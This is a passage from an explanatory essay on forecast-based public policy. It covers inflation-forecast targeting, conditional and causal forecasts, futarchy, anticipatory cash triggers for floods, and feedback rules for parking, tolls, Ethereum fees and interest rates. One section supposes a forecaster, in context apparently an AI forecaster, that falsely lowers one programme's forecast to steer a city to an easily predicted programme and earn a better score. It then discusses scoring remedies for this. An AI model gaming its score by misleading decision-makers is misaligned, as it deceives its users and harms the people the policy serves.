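Suppose forecasters learn of a shock that will add one percentage point to inflation and, for simplicity, that the bank can detect it only through their forecasts. If they expect the policy to work perfectly, they still forecast 2%. But then the bank sees nothing unusual and leaves interest rates alone, and inflation heads for 3%. The 2% forecast is wrong, and forecasters who understood the rule would not have made it.

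The bank could accept a less exact result. Suppose it raises interest rates by *g* points for every point that the forecast is above target, where *g* is the gain, and each point on interest rates takes one point off inflation. If *x* is how far the forecast is above target, then *x* = 1 − *gx*, so

*x* = 1/(1 + *g*)

A gain of 1 leaves expected inflation half a point above target, and a gain of 99 leaves it only a hundredth of a point above. But with a gain of 99, the bank must set interest rates based on that hundredth of a point, and if it misreads the forecast by 0.05 points, it moves rates almost five points too far. Bernanke and Woodford likewise conclude that policies close to strict targeting are likely to have undesirable properties.

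They also find that economies with other forecast-based rules are particularly prone to multiple equilibria. People who expect higher inflation have a reason to borrow and spend now. If the rule does not raise interest rates enough to discourage them, their spending pushes prices up and their expectation comes true, even though nothing else in the economy has changed. Svensson and Woodford (2003), in *Implementing Optimal Policy through Inflation-Forecast Targeting*, show how this can happen when a bank relies on its own forecasts. In a simple model where the past has no direct effect on future inflation or output, a purely forward-looking bank sets interest rates only in response to outside disturbances, such as an oil shock, so it does not react when inflation rises merely because people expected it to. One remedy in their model is for the bank to respond to observed inflation as well,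 raising the interest rate by more than one point for each extra point of inflation.

The economist Scott Sumner accepts that a price carries little information when policy holds it at its target. In a debate on Cato Unbound (2009), he proposes asking traders instead which policy setting would hit the target, and notes that Bernanke and Woodford themselves suggested that a central bank needs this prediction from the market. He describes an auction of contracts on nominal GDP, the total value of spending on output. Traders would state how many contracts they would buy or sell at each possible interest rate or quantity of money, and the central bank would choose the setting at which purchases and sales came closest to balancing.

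Jackson and Sumner (2006), in *Velocity Futures Markets*, avoid the problem in another way, with a contract on the ratio between next period's outcome and the current instrument setting. Suppose the bank wants nominal GDP of 110 and traders expect each unit of money to support 5.5 units of spending. The bank issues 20 units of money. If traders come to expect only 5 units of spending, it issues 22. Expected GDP stays at 110, but the contract's price changes, and the bank uses that price to decide how much money to issue.

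Lars Svensson's answer is for the central bank to rely on its own forecasts. Its staff use a structural model, which represents how interest rates affect the economy, to find the policy that should bring the forecast to the target. Bernanke and Woodford had little complaint with this proposal, according to Woolsey's *Bernanke and Woodford on Targeting the Forecast* (2011). It is also the closest proposal to what central banks do. Woodford's *The Case for Forecast Targeting as a Monetary Policy Strategy* lists the central banks of England, Sweden, Norway and New Zealand among those that base policy on such projections.

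The remaining disagreement is about what forecasters know. Woolsey, who favours using markets, objects that Bernanke and Woodford assume forecasters share one true model of the economy. Nobody has the true model, so he would combine the bank's forecast with private ones. That is a good reason to consult outsiders, but the circularity remains if the bank asks them only to predict inflation.

### A separate forecast for each action

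An AI forecaster that uses news reports can create the same circularity. If city officials ask whether more than 60 people will need hostel beds, the system may answer "no" because it predicts that the city will step in. If officials then do nothing because of the forecast, it will be wrong.

Conditional forecasts avoid this by giving a figure for each action. In the epidemic example, the forecaster would give a 100% chance of an outbreak without distancing and a 0% chance with it. Both figures stay correct whatever the government decides after reading them. Boeken and colleagues cite a familiar example, the UN climate panel's projections of global temperature for different levels of emissions. Their proof that such forecasts work requires that the forecast affect the outcome only through the action, and that nothing else influence both the action and the outcome.

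Even when that condition holds, the forecaster may have a reason to mislead. Suppose jobs programme A has a 60% chance of meeting its target, programme B has a 10% chance, and the city will pick whichever has the higher forecast. The city can score only the forecast for the programme it picks, so no ordinary score will expose a false forecast for the other. An honest forecaster leads the city to pick A and expects a Brier score of 0.24, where lower is better. A forecaster who falsely gives A a 5% chance leads the city to pick B and expects a score of 0.09, because B's failure is easy to predict.

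Boeken and colleagues prove that standard scoring rules generally fail when forecasts influence outcomes, even if a correct conditional forecast exists. One of their solutions rewards the forecaster partly according to how well the outcome suits the decision-maker. In the jobs example, the forecaster would then lose by sending the city to B. The reward has to reflect what the city really wants, which is difficult to write down.

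### When the choice of action is itself a clue

Governments tend to act when they are worried. A conditional forecast can therefore mix the effect of an action with the circumstances that led to it. Suppose half of all flu seasons are severe and half are mild, and a government has used distancing mostly in the severe ones:

| Season | Action | Seasons | Chance of an outbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | Distancing | 40 | 60% |
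| Severe | None | 10 | 80% |
| Mild | Distancing | 10 | 10% |
| Mild | None | 40 | 20% |

Distancing lowers the risk in both kinds of season. But outbreaks followed in 25 of the 50 seasons with distancing (50%) and in 16 of the 50 without it (32%). A forecaster who knows the government's habits but not the severity of the coming season would correctly give those two figures. A government that chose the action with the lower forecast risk would never use distancing.

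The government needs to know what would happen if it imposed each action regardless of the circumstances. Statisticians write the outbreak risk under imposed distancing as P(outbreak | do(distancing)), to distinguish it from P(outbreak | distancing), the chance of an outbreak in the seasons when distancing happens. Distancing in all 100 seasons would give an outbreak risk of 35%, compared with 50% for no distancing, which reverses the ranking given by the conditional probabilities.

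A forecaster who knows how severe the season is can avoid the mistake by giving separate forecasts for severe and mild seasons. The problem returns if officials act on information the forecaster lacks, such as a confidential report from hospitals.

### Futarchy and the case for a lottery

The economist Robin Hanson has proposed making conditional forecasts the basis of government. Under his system, called futarchy, elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare, and betting markets would determine which policies to adopt. For each proposal, one market would take bets on future welfare if the proposal became law, and another would take bets on future welfare if it did not. After the decision, the market for the option not taken would refund its bets. The proposal would become law if traders expected clearly higher welfare with it than without it.

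Futarchy is attractive because traders who let their politics distort their predictions lose money, and anyone who knows something useful can profit from it. Hanson's approach also resembles Sumner's auction, in which traders make predictions for each possible setting of the policy instrument. On Cato Unbound, Sumner reports that Hanson preferred this auction to the simpler futures scheme that Sumner favoured. Sumner worried that the auction would require officials to choose the instrument, and that if they chose interest rates, there might be no rate at or above zero that balanced the bets.

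But a price that depends on adoption is a conditional forecast, so it can mix the effect of a policy with the circumstances in which it is adopted, as the flu figures do. Letting the market make the decision reduces this risk, because officials can no longer act on private information, but does not eliminate it. Suppose programme A would help 50 families. Programme B would help either 90 or none, with equal chances, and a study will reveal which before the market closes. Traders know that the city will adopt B only if the study is favourable, and that they will get their money back otherwise. They will therefore price B as though it helped 90 families, although its average is 45. This does no harm if the city waits for the study, but a policy that followed the price hour by hour would switch to B immediately and help five fewer families on average than A would.

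Supporters of futarchy reply that the government could decide some cases, perhaps 5%, by lottery and count only the bets on those cases. Because the lottery's result would not depend on how severe the flu season is, traders would have a reason to price distancing at its causal figure of 35%. Randomising also helps with the dishonest forecaster. Boeken and colleagues discuss a method from 2011 that weights each score by the inverse of the probability of the action taken, so that a forecaster no longer gains by steering the city to an easily predicted programme.

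If a lottery means that the market refunds 95% of bets, traders have little reason to do careful research unless the remaining bets pay far more. The lottery would also give some districts what everyone believes is the worse policy, and officials would have to carry it out. People might accept that for the wording of a tax reminder, but probably not for protection against an epidemic. For a one-off decision such as joining a currency union, traders would also have to believe that the government would follow the result. A government could limit the harm by holding lotteries only when the forecasts for two policies were close, though it would then learn little about the other cases.

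### Asking an AI for the causal answer

An AI forecaster can answer a question without a bet, so an agency can ask it directly for a causal estimate. The agency could ask how likely an outbreak would be if a lottery imposed distancing next Monday, whatever the current number of cases, instead of asking for the chance of an outbreak "if the government uses distancing". The lottery makes clear that the action is not evidence that officials are worried. An agency could cheaply do this for dozens of possible actions, including ones too unusual to attract traders.

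The system may still get the answer wrong, because most of the records it learned from describe governments that chose their policies in response to circumstances. The agency can ask it to list the circumstances that affect both the decision and the outcome, and give a forecast for each. With the flu figures, it would estimate a 60% risk under distancing in severe seasons and 10% in mild ones. Since the two are equally common, the average is 35%, which is the correct causal figure. This works only if the list includes every important circumstance, which a fluent explanation doesn't guarantee.

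A good forecasting record does not show that a system can recommend the right policy. A system that gave 50% and 32% in the flu example would be perfectly calibrated and would still recommend the wrong one. A more relevant test is to have the system predict the results of randomised trials before publication, because trials assign the action at random and so measure its effect. An agency choosing between eviction-prevention schemes could test the system on trials of housing and cash programmes, and treat the system's causal estimates as no more than advice until it had predicted enough of the results correctly.

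## Releasing money when a forecast crosses a threshold

A trigger based on a river's height mostly avoids the problem of forecasts that change their own outcomes, but its designers still have to make several choices. *The Importance of Being Early?* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2026) describes how WFP made these choices for a scheme that paid 23,434 poor households along the Jamuna River in northern Bangladesh in July 2020.

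### Designing a trigger

A designer first defines the hazard and how severe it must be to release money. The Jamuna plan covered river floods of a size that comes about once every five years. A narrow definition leaves other disasters uncovered. The Red Cross and Red Crescent federation's *Pilot phase Review* (IFRC, 2025) describes severe floods in Pakistan in September 2025 that did not activate a plan for the Kabul River. Much of the damage in that region came from cloudbursts and flash floods in places the plan did not cover.

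The Jamuna plan used forecasts from the Global Flood Awareness System (GloFAS), a European service, and from Bangladesh's own flood centre. Involving the national forecaster can prevent a dispute later. CARE's *The gap between building anticipatory action frameworks and their activation* (2026) reports that in Ethiopia in 2024, forecasts repeatedly met WFP's flood trigger, but the authorities declined to approve the activation because the forecasts conflicted with government data.

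The next choice is the lead time. Paying earlier gives people longer to prepare, but earlier forecasts are usually less certain. WFP therefore acted in two stages. On 4 July, forecasts gave a better than 50% chance that the river would carry over 100,000 cubic metres a second for three days running, about ten days later. WFP then began telephoning households to check their details. On 11 July, a five-day forecast put the water above the payment threshold, which was 0.85 metres over the danger level. More than half of the households received their money on 14 July, three days before the predicted peak.

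Some hazards leave too little time to act on a forecast. In *Managing basis risks effectively*, Thompson and Gibbins (2026), who surveyed and interviewed people working on schemes that release money based on forecasts, explain that this was true of most cyclones until recently. Agencies have since gained a little time by working faster. They could gain more by accepting less certain forecasts or by investing in better ones.

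The area a trigger covers also matters, because one forecast rarely suits every village. The Jamuna trigger used a single gauge for 131 unions (the smallest administrative units), where floods peaked at different times. Households received the cash an average of seven days before their local peak, but WFP sent the last payments on 30 July, nearly two weeks after the river's predicted peak.

A flood warning doesn't leave enough time to draw up a list of recipients, so WFP used existing lists from aid programmes and government safety nets. It aimed to pay 40,000 households and reached 38,000 by phone. But it had time to contract only one of 16 mobile-money companies, and it left out households without a working account at that company.

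The money must also be arranged in advance. After the 2019 floods, when there was no such arrangement, cash from the same UN emergency fund reached people 100 days after the peak. In 2025, Pakistan's Red Crescent had a larger plan, and its triggers were reached on two stretches of river at the end of August. Its usual fund could not pay because final approval was still pending, so German donors paid instead. The drawback of setting money aside is that much of it sits unused. WFP's *Anticipatory Action Year in Focus 2025* (2026) records $89 million in pre-arranged finance and about $35 million disbursed. A pool that covers many places needs less idle money than separate funds, because disasters rarely strike everywhere at once.

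Finally, a plan needs a stopping rule. One practitioner interviewed by Thompson and Gibbins would have liked to deactivate a trigger during a slow-moving event. The rule has to keep the scheme from switching on and off as the forecast fluctuates. It could start deliveries when the forecast probability reached 40% and halt the remaining ones only if it fell below 20%. A stopping rule is less useful for mobile money, which is hard to recall once sent. A plan may also limit the number of payouts. Cameroon's cholera plan allows two activations in five years, CARE reports, so it would not fund the response to a third outbreak in that period.

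### Deriving the threshold from cost and loss

Suppose acting early costs *C* and, if the flood comes, prevents a loss of *L*. If the chance of a flood is *p*, acting prevents an average loss of *pL*. It is therefore worth acting when *pL* > *C*, which means

*p* > *C*/*L*

If sending money and supplies to a village costs 100 and would prevent 400 of damage, the threshold is 25%:

| True chance of flood | Average loss prevented | Cost | Average net gain |
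|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 60 | 100 | −40 |
| 25% | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 30% | 120 | 100 | 20 |
| 60% | 240 | 100 | 140 |

*L* includes only the loss that acting early can avoid. If a flood would destroy property worth 2,000 but early action would save only 400 of it, *L* is 400.

The rule depends on calibration. If the forecast is 30%, officials expect to gain 20 by acting, but if floods follow only 15% of such forecasts, they lose 40 on average. Miscalibration does no harm when the forecast and the true chance are on the same side of the threshold. If the forecast is 60% and the true chance is 40%, the government should still act. An agency that suspected a new AI forecaster was doubling the true risk could wait for a forecast of 50%, but if the suspicion were wrong, it would sometimes fail to act when it should.

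Cheaper actions justify lower thresholds. A warning that costs 5 and prevents 100 of damage is worth sending whenever the chance of that damage is above 5%. *Fast Action for Floods* (Christian, Dunsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a plan in Nepal that required a 70% chance of a flood before agencies started to prepare, and used the same percentage in one of its tests for sending cash. Preparing costs much less than sending cash, so a lower threshold would probably have been better for the preparation stage.

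*C* is hard to estimate because the real cost of acting can differ from the amount spent. Cash sent to a poor family before a flood that never comes still helps the family. If that help is worth 60 out of every 100 spent, the net cost of acting is 40 and the threshold falls to 10%. But a false alarm in June could empty a fund that people will need in August, which would make the real cost higher than 100.

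The rule also assumes that the alternative to paying early is paying nothing. If the government would send the same money after a flood anyway, paying early adds to its spending only when no flood comes. Let *B* be the benefit of receiving the money early instead of late, and count money sent on a false alarm as wasted. Paying early is then worthwhile when *pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or

*p* > *C*/(*C* + *B*)

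With a cost of 100, the threshold is 20% if *B* is 400, but 80% if *B* is 25. The case for acting on uncertain forecasts therefore depends heavily on how much more money helps when it arrives early rather than late.

These formulas cover single decisions, but a scheme also has annual costs for forecasting, training and keeping lists current. Donors want to know how often a scheme must activate to justify those costs, according to Anticipation Hub's *Beyond ‘Does it work?’*. Suppose they total 30 a year and the government acts only on forecasts of 50%. Each activation in the original example then brings an average net gain of 100, so the scheme needs about three activations every ten years to break even.

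### Basis risk

Basis risk is the risk that a trigger fires and no harm follows (a false alarm), or that harm occurs without the trigger firing (a miss). Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but causes more misses, and only a better forecast can reduce both.

Thompson and Gibbins separate errors due to chance from errors due to a faulty model. If a well-calibrated trigger fires at a forecast probability of 75%, no event follows a quarter of the time, as intended. If no event follows half the time, the model is wrong and needs correcting. One false alarm isn't enough to tell which kind of error occurred. An insurer can average chance errors over many places and years, but a village that gets no money before a flood isn't helped by a correct payment elsewhere.

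A model can fail because of one ordinary input. In 2016 an African drought-insurance scheme at first paid Malawi nothing during a severe drought, partly because its model used inappropriate data on which crops farmers had planted. A sharp cut-off adds another risk, because a small difference in one estimate can decide whether money is paid. Mexico had a catastrophe bond, a type of bond that pays out if a disaster meets set conditions. Its payout depended on a hurricane's central air pressure. The bond paid nothing after Hurricane Odile in 2014, and readings by an amateur "hurricane chaser" had strongly influenced the pressure estimate.

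Thompson and Gibbins suggest payouts that rise gradually, so that a small measurement error changes the payment only slightly. The drawback is that these schemes are more complex. One person they interviewed had chosen a scheme with more basis risk because the countries buying cover did not understand the more accurate model. That can be reasonable, since officials who do not understand a trigger are unlikely to defend it after its first false alarm.

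### GiveDirectly's AI-triggered payments

GiveDirectly first tried paying people before floods in Mozambique in March 2023, as Cyclone Freddy approached for the second time. It used a Google forecasting model that had been checked against 50 years of river levels, the only data available. When the model predicted dangerous levels, GiveDirectly sent $225 each to 4,183 people in 11 villages, about $940,000 in all. Those villages did not flood severely, but some nearby villages that the charity had not enrolled did.

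The scheme failed at its main task of reaching the people about to suffer the worst flooding, and the forecast was only part of the reason. GiveDirectly could see that the cyclone would probably hit hardest far to the north, but it had enrolled only 22 villages and could not pay anyone else. Its river-level trigger also did not cover flash floods from heavy rain. The money was still useful, since 90% of recipients had been through a significant flood in the previous year and many used it to prepare for the next one.

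For its 2024 scheme in Kogi, Nigeria, GiveDirectly enrolled people more widely and made the trigger more local, using the 20% threshold described earlier with Google's forecasts and residents' daily reports. All 53 communities flooded that October, so there were no false alarms. This is weaker evidence for the AI than it seems, because GiveDirectly had picked communities that were especially prone to flooding. Since none stayed dry, the pilot could not test whether the forecasts could be used to distinguish dangerous places from safe ones.

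GiveDirectly's summary says the scheme paid more than 4,600 people before the peak. But that total includes everyone in the two wards where staff had paused payments. They made up about 30% of recipients and got their money after the peak.

Other people never got onto the list. About 38,000 people registered by phone, and 18,000 of them said they lived in the chosen wards. After thousands of calls and visits, GiveDirectly confirmed 4,600 as eligible. Some of those it turned down lived elsewhere, but others were people whom community leaders did not recognise or staff could not reach after five calls and two visits. People without phones could not register in the usual way. A 2016 survey found that about 85% of rural people in Kogi owned or could use a mobile phone, and GiveDirectly notes that those without one are likely to be among the poorest.

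The reported benefits are large. Recipients' median weekly income rose from 4,500 to 10,000 naira, and the share facing food shortages fell from 97% to 7%. But these figures compare recipients before and after, without a control group. Families may recover as the water recedes and markets reopen, even without cash. Recipients also got a second payment of $210 after the flood, twice the size of the first. The figures therefore cannot show how much of the improvement came from the cash, or how much came from sending some of it early.

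### How much early money helps

A randomised trial is a better way to answer that question. Christian and colleagues randomly assigned 300 villages in Bangladesh and 138 in Nepal to receive money early or late, with the same sum for every group within a country. In Bangladesh in 2024, households received about $41. The early group got it two days before the flood peaked, a second group a month after the peak, and a third two months after. In Nepal in 2022, households received about $115. The early group's money began to arrive two days after the peak, and the late group waited about six weeks.

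The researchers first surveyed households when only the early group had received its money. Across both countries, the early group scored 2.4% higher on an index of diet, though this was only borderline significant (p = 0.06). They also scored 6.8% lower on an index of coping measures such as skipping meals, and their life satisfaction was 0.18 standard deviations higher. In Bangladesh they had borrowed $9 less. The researchers found no clear change in wages or business income.

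The differences in diet and mental health mostly disappeared once the late group had been paid, because that group caught up. About six weeks after the early payment, households that had received it still ate better than the third group in Bangladesh, which had received nothing, so the benefit had not simply worn off. Early payment gave families several better weeks during a flood with no visible harm later, but the trial found little sign that it changed their longer-term prospects.

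The trial provides evidence about *B* in the formula above, the benefit of early money, in places where a flood did come. It did not measure the cost of false alarms. It also did not test targeting, because WFP chose the recipients in every group before the flood. An agency that acts early may pay the wrong villages, as GiveDirectly did in Mozambique, while one that waits can see which villages flooded. The trial used conventional forecasts from GloFAS and national agencies, so it does not show that AI forecasts improve such schemes. The "early" money in Nepal came after the peak, so part of the evidence is about fast relief.

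The 2020 payments along the Jamuna seem to have had larger effects. Pople and colleagues compared recipients with households on the same lists that had missed out because they lacked a working account with the right company. Recipients were more likely to have moved people and livestock to safety, and 62% less likely to recall going a whole day without eating during the floods. Three months later, their children were 5% more likely to have had three meals the previous day. The study was not randomised, and people with working accounts may have differed in ways the researchers could not check. It also compared cash with no cash, so it does not show how much of the benefit came from paying early.

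### False activations and neglected plans

Such schemes are now common. Anticipation Hub's *Anticipatory action reached 9.6 million people in 2025* (2026) reports 146 activations across 54 countries in 2025, with almost $120 million released. Reviews of how the triggers performed are less positive.

IFRC examined five activations of its simplified plans up to June 2025, and the hazard occurred in only three. Two false alarms in five would be acceptable under a 25% threshold, and five activations are too few to judge by anyway. Timing is a more serious concern, because in two of the three cases where the hazard occurred, the activation happened much closer to the event than planned. In Djibouti, where the flood peak never came, the fund's money arrived seven days after the official notice, and the national society had already begun work with its own money.

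CARE surveyed organisations about 31 plans and found that 16 had never activated. This alone does not show that the triggers were bad, because six plans were unfinished and 11 had been completed only in 2025. Even a perfect trigger for a once-in-five-years flood has about a 51% chance of not activating in three years. But in some cases the failure to activate was clearly a fault. In the Philippines, one organisation's typhoon plan did not activate for a long period although disasters kept occurring.

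When a trigger misses a disaster, the plan can be corrected quickly. In Madagascar, Cyclone Fytia struck at the end of January 2026 without meeting the trigger of a plan finished three months earlier. The Red Cross and the government's disaster agency revised the plan at once, and it activated before Cyclone Gezani on 10 February. One success is weak evidence that the new trigger is better, and a team that loosened its trigger after every miss would eventually have too many false alarms.

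CARE also found that at least 12 of the 15 plans that had activated did so within a year of completion. Some were too new to have had a second year, but the pattern suggests that plans deteriorate as staff leave, phone numbers change and river channels shift. Anticipation Hub's *Closing the gap between planning and action* explains that donors often pay to build a plan or to carry it out, but not to maintain it in between. GPPi, a research institute in Berlin, evaluated German funding and found that even the links between building plans and financing their activation were often weak. An AI forecast adds to the upkeep because someone has to keep checking it against local conditions, a lesson that NetHope's *AI Supported Triggers for Cash Transfers, GiveDirectly* (2025) draws from GiveDirectly's work in Nigeria and Bangladesh.

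### Triggers based on measured data

A government can avoid forecast error by waiting for measured data. In 2019 the economist Claudia Sahm proposed that the United States automatically send people money when the three-month average of the unemployment rate rises at least half a percentage point above its lowest level in the previous 12 months. If the low was 3.6%, payments would begin when the average reached 4.1%. Unemployment has usually risen that much within the first few months of a recession. Payments would arrive after some people had lost their jobs, but often sooner than if Congress had to debate each round of payments.

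Measured data can still cause a false alarm, because the unemployment rate is only a proxy for a recession. In July 2024 unemployment rose enough to cross Sahm's threshold, partly because more people were looking for work, but no recession followed.

The rule for stopping payments matters too, as an existing American scheme shows. Under its basic trigger, a state pays extra weeks of unemployment benefit when the unemployment rate among insured workers is at least 5% and at least 20% above its average in the same period of the previous two years. If unemployment stays high for long enough, that average rises until the rate is no longer 20% above it, and the extra benefits end while jobs are still scarce. After the 2008 recession, Congress temporarily let states compare the rate with an earlier year so that the benefits could continue.

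The World Bank's pandemic bonds show how badly a trigger based on measurements can work. In 2017 the bank sold investors $320 million of bonds that paid high interest. If an outbreak met certain conditions, the investors would lose money and the bank would pass it to poor countries. For a coronavirus, the outbreak had to be at least 12 weeks old and still growing, and it had to have killed at least 250 people in eligible countries, with at least 20 deaths in each of two countries.

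An Ebola outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2018 killed more than 2,000 people, but the bonds paid nothing because no second country had 20 deaths. Covid-19 met the conditions only in mid-April 2020, 11 weeks after the World Health Organization declared an international emergency. The bonds and related insurance contracts then released about $196 million for 64 countries, an average of about $3 million each. The bank dropped its plans for a second issue.

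The cost-loss rule helps to explain the failure. By the time an outbreak has met all those conditions, *p* is close to 100%, but much of the loss that early money could have avoided has already happened. The conditions suited investors, who needed something objective to price and would lose money on a false alarm. Thompson and Gibbins note that schemes financed by markets generally need fixed, measurable triggers for this reason. The Start Fund, an emergency fund for aid charities, instead uses a committee that weighs the evidence and can release money for threats that are hard to model, as it did ahead of a feared disease outbreak in Madagascar. Committees can be slower and less consistent than a fixed trigger, but this one did not have to wait for a set number of deaths.

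## Setting prices and funding continuously

A toll, a parking charge or a budget can change a little each time new figures arrive, whereas a trigger releases money once. Each price change also affects the next figures, so the size of the changes helps determine whether the price settles or swings.

### The control loop

Suppose 100 drivers would park in a shopping district if parking were free, and each dollar on the hourly price deters ten of them:

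demand = 100 − 10 × price

The city wants 60 drivers to park there, which would happen at a price of $4. It doesn't know this formula, so it starts with a guess and adjusts the price after each count:

new price = old price + gain × (demand − 60)

This is a control loop in which the city measures the gap between demand and its target, multiplies the gap by the gain, changes the price by that amount and waits for the next count. The bridge formula described earlier set the toll directly from the forecast. It could keep the toll above $4 only while forecast traffic was above target, so if $4 was too low, some excess traffic always remained. The parking rule instead adjusts the previous price and stops only when the gap is gone.

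A price that is a dollar too low attracts ten extra drivers, so each adjustment multiplies the error in the price by 1 − 10 × gain. The table shows what happens when the city starts at $3.50.

| Period | Gain 0.05 | Gain 0.15 | Gain 0.25 | Gain 0.15, late counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3.50 | $3.50 | $3.50 | $3.50 |
| 2 | $3.75 | $4.25 | $4.75 | $4.25 |
| 3 | $3.88 | $3.88 | $2.88 | $5.00 |
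| 4 | $3.94 | $4.06 | $5.69 | $4.63 |
| 5 | $3.97 | $3.97 | $1.47 | $3.13 |
| 6 | $3.98 | $4.02 | $7.80 | $2.19 |

A gain of 0.05 halves the error each time. A gain of 0.15 overshoots, but the error still halves each time and the price settles. With a gain of 0.25, each error is one and a half times as large as the last and in the opposite direction. In the final column, the gain is 0.15 but each count arrives one period late, so the city raises the price again after drivers have already begun to leave, and the swings grow. In this example, the price settles only if the gain is below 0.2 when counts arrive on time, or below 0.1 when they arrive one period late.

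Those limits depend on how strongly drivers respond to the price, and that response can change. If a new garage opens nearby and each dollar starts to deter 20 drivers, a gain of 0.15 will make the price diverge even when the counts arrive promptly.

A higher gain also makes the price more sensitive to errors in the counts. Gains of 0.05 and 0.15 correct a wrong price equally fast. But if the counts contain random errors with a standard deviation of five drivers, the price varies around $4 with a standard deviation of about 29 cents at the lower gain and 87 cents at the higher one.

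When the latest count is delayed, the city can use a forecast of current demand instead. A gain of 0.15 works again if the forecast is accurate. But the forecast has to account for the effect of the latest price, and this can cause the same equilibrium problems as targeting private inflation forecasts.

A biased forecast causes a lasting error in the price. If the forecast always overstates demand by five drivers, the rule stops adjusting the price when the forecast is 60 and actual demand is 55. The price then stays at $4.50, which is 50 cents too high. Changing the gain doesn't help. The city has to compare each forecast with the actual count and subtract the average error from later forecasts.

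### Parking in San Francisco

San Francisco began adjusting parking meter prices to demand in a pilot in 2011 and extended the system to the whole city in 2018. *Citywide Meter Rate Adjustments*, from the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency (SFMTA), describes the rule. The agency adds 25 cents to the hourly rate where a block's average occupancy is above 80%, subtracts 25 cents where it is below 60%, and otherwise leaves the rate alone. About once a quarter, it adjusts the rates, which can differ by block, by time of day, and between weekdays and weekends.

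The price changes by 25 cents whether a block is 81% full or completely full. Large swings are unlikely, because a 25-cent change would have to move occupancy across the entire 20-point target range for the next adjustment to reverse it. But the system is slow. Raising a block's price from $2 to $6 would take 16 adjustments, or about four years.

The rule responds to past occupancy and does not use forecasts. During the pilot, SFMTA measured occupancy with sensors in the ground. When they wore out at the end of 2013, it turned them off and developed a model to estimate occupancy from meter payments. If that model consistently overestimated occupancy, prices would end up too high, as they would with forecasts that were consistently too high.

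*Is the Curb 80% Full or 20% Empty?* (Millard-Ball, Weinberger and Hampshire, 2014) compared 256 pilot blocks with blocks where prices did not change. On average, each of the first ten price adjustments brought a pilot block only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points closer to the target range. The paper still estimates that the programme halved cruising, which means driving around looking for a space. Drivers might not have noticed, because parking in the pilot areas did not become easier to find. It became harder to find in the comparison areas as the local economy recovered. The cruising estimates come from a simulation, and they may not reflect the effect of prices alone, because the programme also gave drivers better information and easier ways to pay.

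The agency's own results are more favourable. SFMTA's *SFpark Evaluation Shows Parking Easier, Cheaper in Pilot Areas* reports that occupancy in the pilot areas was in the target range 31% more often. The average meter rate also fell from $2.69 to $2.58, according to SFMTA's *SFpark*, so the pilot was not simply a way to raise prices.

Nguyen and Tran (2025), in *The Trade-Offs of Curbside Parking*, estimate larger benefits for the citywide system. They modelled drivers' choices using data for June 2019 and compared the city's prices with the uniform price that would raise the most revenue. In the model, the city's prices brought in almost 30% more revenue and reduced cruising trips by about 69%. This is good evidence for charging different prices on different streets and at different times, but weaker evidence for adjusting them every quarter, since a city could set varied prices once and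 leave them unchanged.

Average occupancy is also only a proxy for how easily drivers can park. Millard-Ball and colleagues describe a block that is empty half the time, then fills quickly and stays full. Its average occupancy is about 50%, so San Francisco's rule would lower the price, even though most drivers who try to park there find it full.

### Motorway tolls that change within minutes

A motorway lane can become congested within minutes, so toll systems have to adjust much faster than parking meters. On Interstate 405 near Seattle, drivers can pay to use express lanes that run beside free ones. Every five minutes, an algorithm calculates new tolls from the speed and number of vehicles recorded by sensors in the road, then rounds each toll to the nearest 25 cents (Cook and Li, 2024, *Value Pricing or Lexus Lanes?*). The Washington State Legislature set the legal target of keeping average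 speeds above 45 miles an hour for at least 90% of peak time.

Minnesota uses a simpler system, which Janson and Levinson describe in *HOT or Not*. Every three minutes, it uses a table to convert the density of traffic in the toll lane into a price between 25 cents and $8. It averages density over the previous six minutes, which smooths out brief fluctuations but adds some delay.

Janson and Levinson also changed the tolls in three field experiments, and found that more drivers used the lanes when the toll was higher. They suggest that drivers took a high toll as a sign of heavy congestion ahead. Drivers paid about $60 to $120 for each hour they saved, probably in part because they overestimated how much time the lane would save.

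A control loop that raises tolls to reduce traffic fails if higher tolls attract drivers, because each increase pushes traffic further above its target and the toll rises to its limit. One remedy is to show drivers estimated travel times in both the free and the toll lanes, as some signs on Interstate 405 do, so that they have less reason to guess those times from the price.

How a system measures traffic can matter as much as its pricing formula. On Interstate 66 in Virginia, tolls had no cap and changed every six minutes. *Dynamic Tolling Done Right* (Dawid, 2018) reports that they reached $40 on the second day of tolling, in December 2017. The following July, officials changed how the system calculated the amount of traffic. Tolls fell in August, when traffic was lighter, but an official told WTOP that they would have fallen less without the change (*Virginia lowers tolls for solo-drivers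 on Interstate 66*, 2018).

### Ethereum's base fee

Ethereum, a network of computers that keeps a shared record of transactions, adjusts its price faster still. The network adds transactions in batches called blocks, about one every 12 seconds, and charges a base fee that changes with every block. Since August 2021 it has used a rule that aims for half-full blocks:

new fee = old fee × (1 + ⅛ × (block size − target) ÷ target)

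A full block is twice the target size, so it raises the fee by 12.5%, while an empty block lowers it by 12.5%. Six full blocks in a row double the fee in just over a minute.

*Dynamical Analysis of the EIP-1559 Ethereum Fee Market* (Leonardos, Monnot and colleagues, 2021), written before the network adopted the rule, proves that the fee settles if the step size, the ⅛ in the formula, is small enough. With larger steps, the fee can become unstable or even chaotic, never settling into a regular cycle. Its swings can't keep growing as those of the parking price did with a gain of 0.25, because the fee stays within limits that the paper derives. Each change in the fee is also limited, because no block can be more than full or less than empty.

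Ethereum's rule, like the parking and toll systems, responds to measurements. None of these pricing rules, as their publishers describe them, uses a forecast or machine learning. Forecasts are less useful when a new count arrives every few seconds or minutes, though a toll system might still benefit from predicting a traffic jam before the lane fills.

### Interest rates and the Taylor rule

The best-known formula for setting interest rates is the Taylor rule, which the economist John Taylor proposed in 1993:

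interest rate = 2 + inflation + 0.5 × (inflation − 2) + 0.5 × output gap

The output gap is the percentage by which the economy's output is above the level it can sustain. With inflation at 4%, the rule gives an interest rate of 7.5% if output is 1% above that level and 5.5% if output is 3% below it.

The two coefficients of 0.5 are gains, and a central bank has to choose them. A committee that cared more about unemployment might double the coefficient on the output gap, which would give a rate of 4% in the second case. The formula therefore includes a judgement about how much unemployment to accept in order to reduce inflation faster. The bank also has to estimate the output gap, because nobody can observe it directly. With Taylor's coefficients, an error of two percentage points in the estimate changes the interest rate by one point.

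Central banks consult such formulas but are not bound by them. The Federal Reserve, for example, has often published comparisons of its interest rate with the rates several rules would give. A large difference gives outsiders a reason to ask for an explanation, though it does not show that the central bank is wrong.

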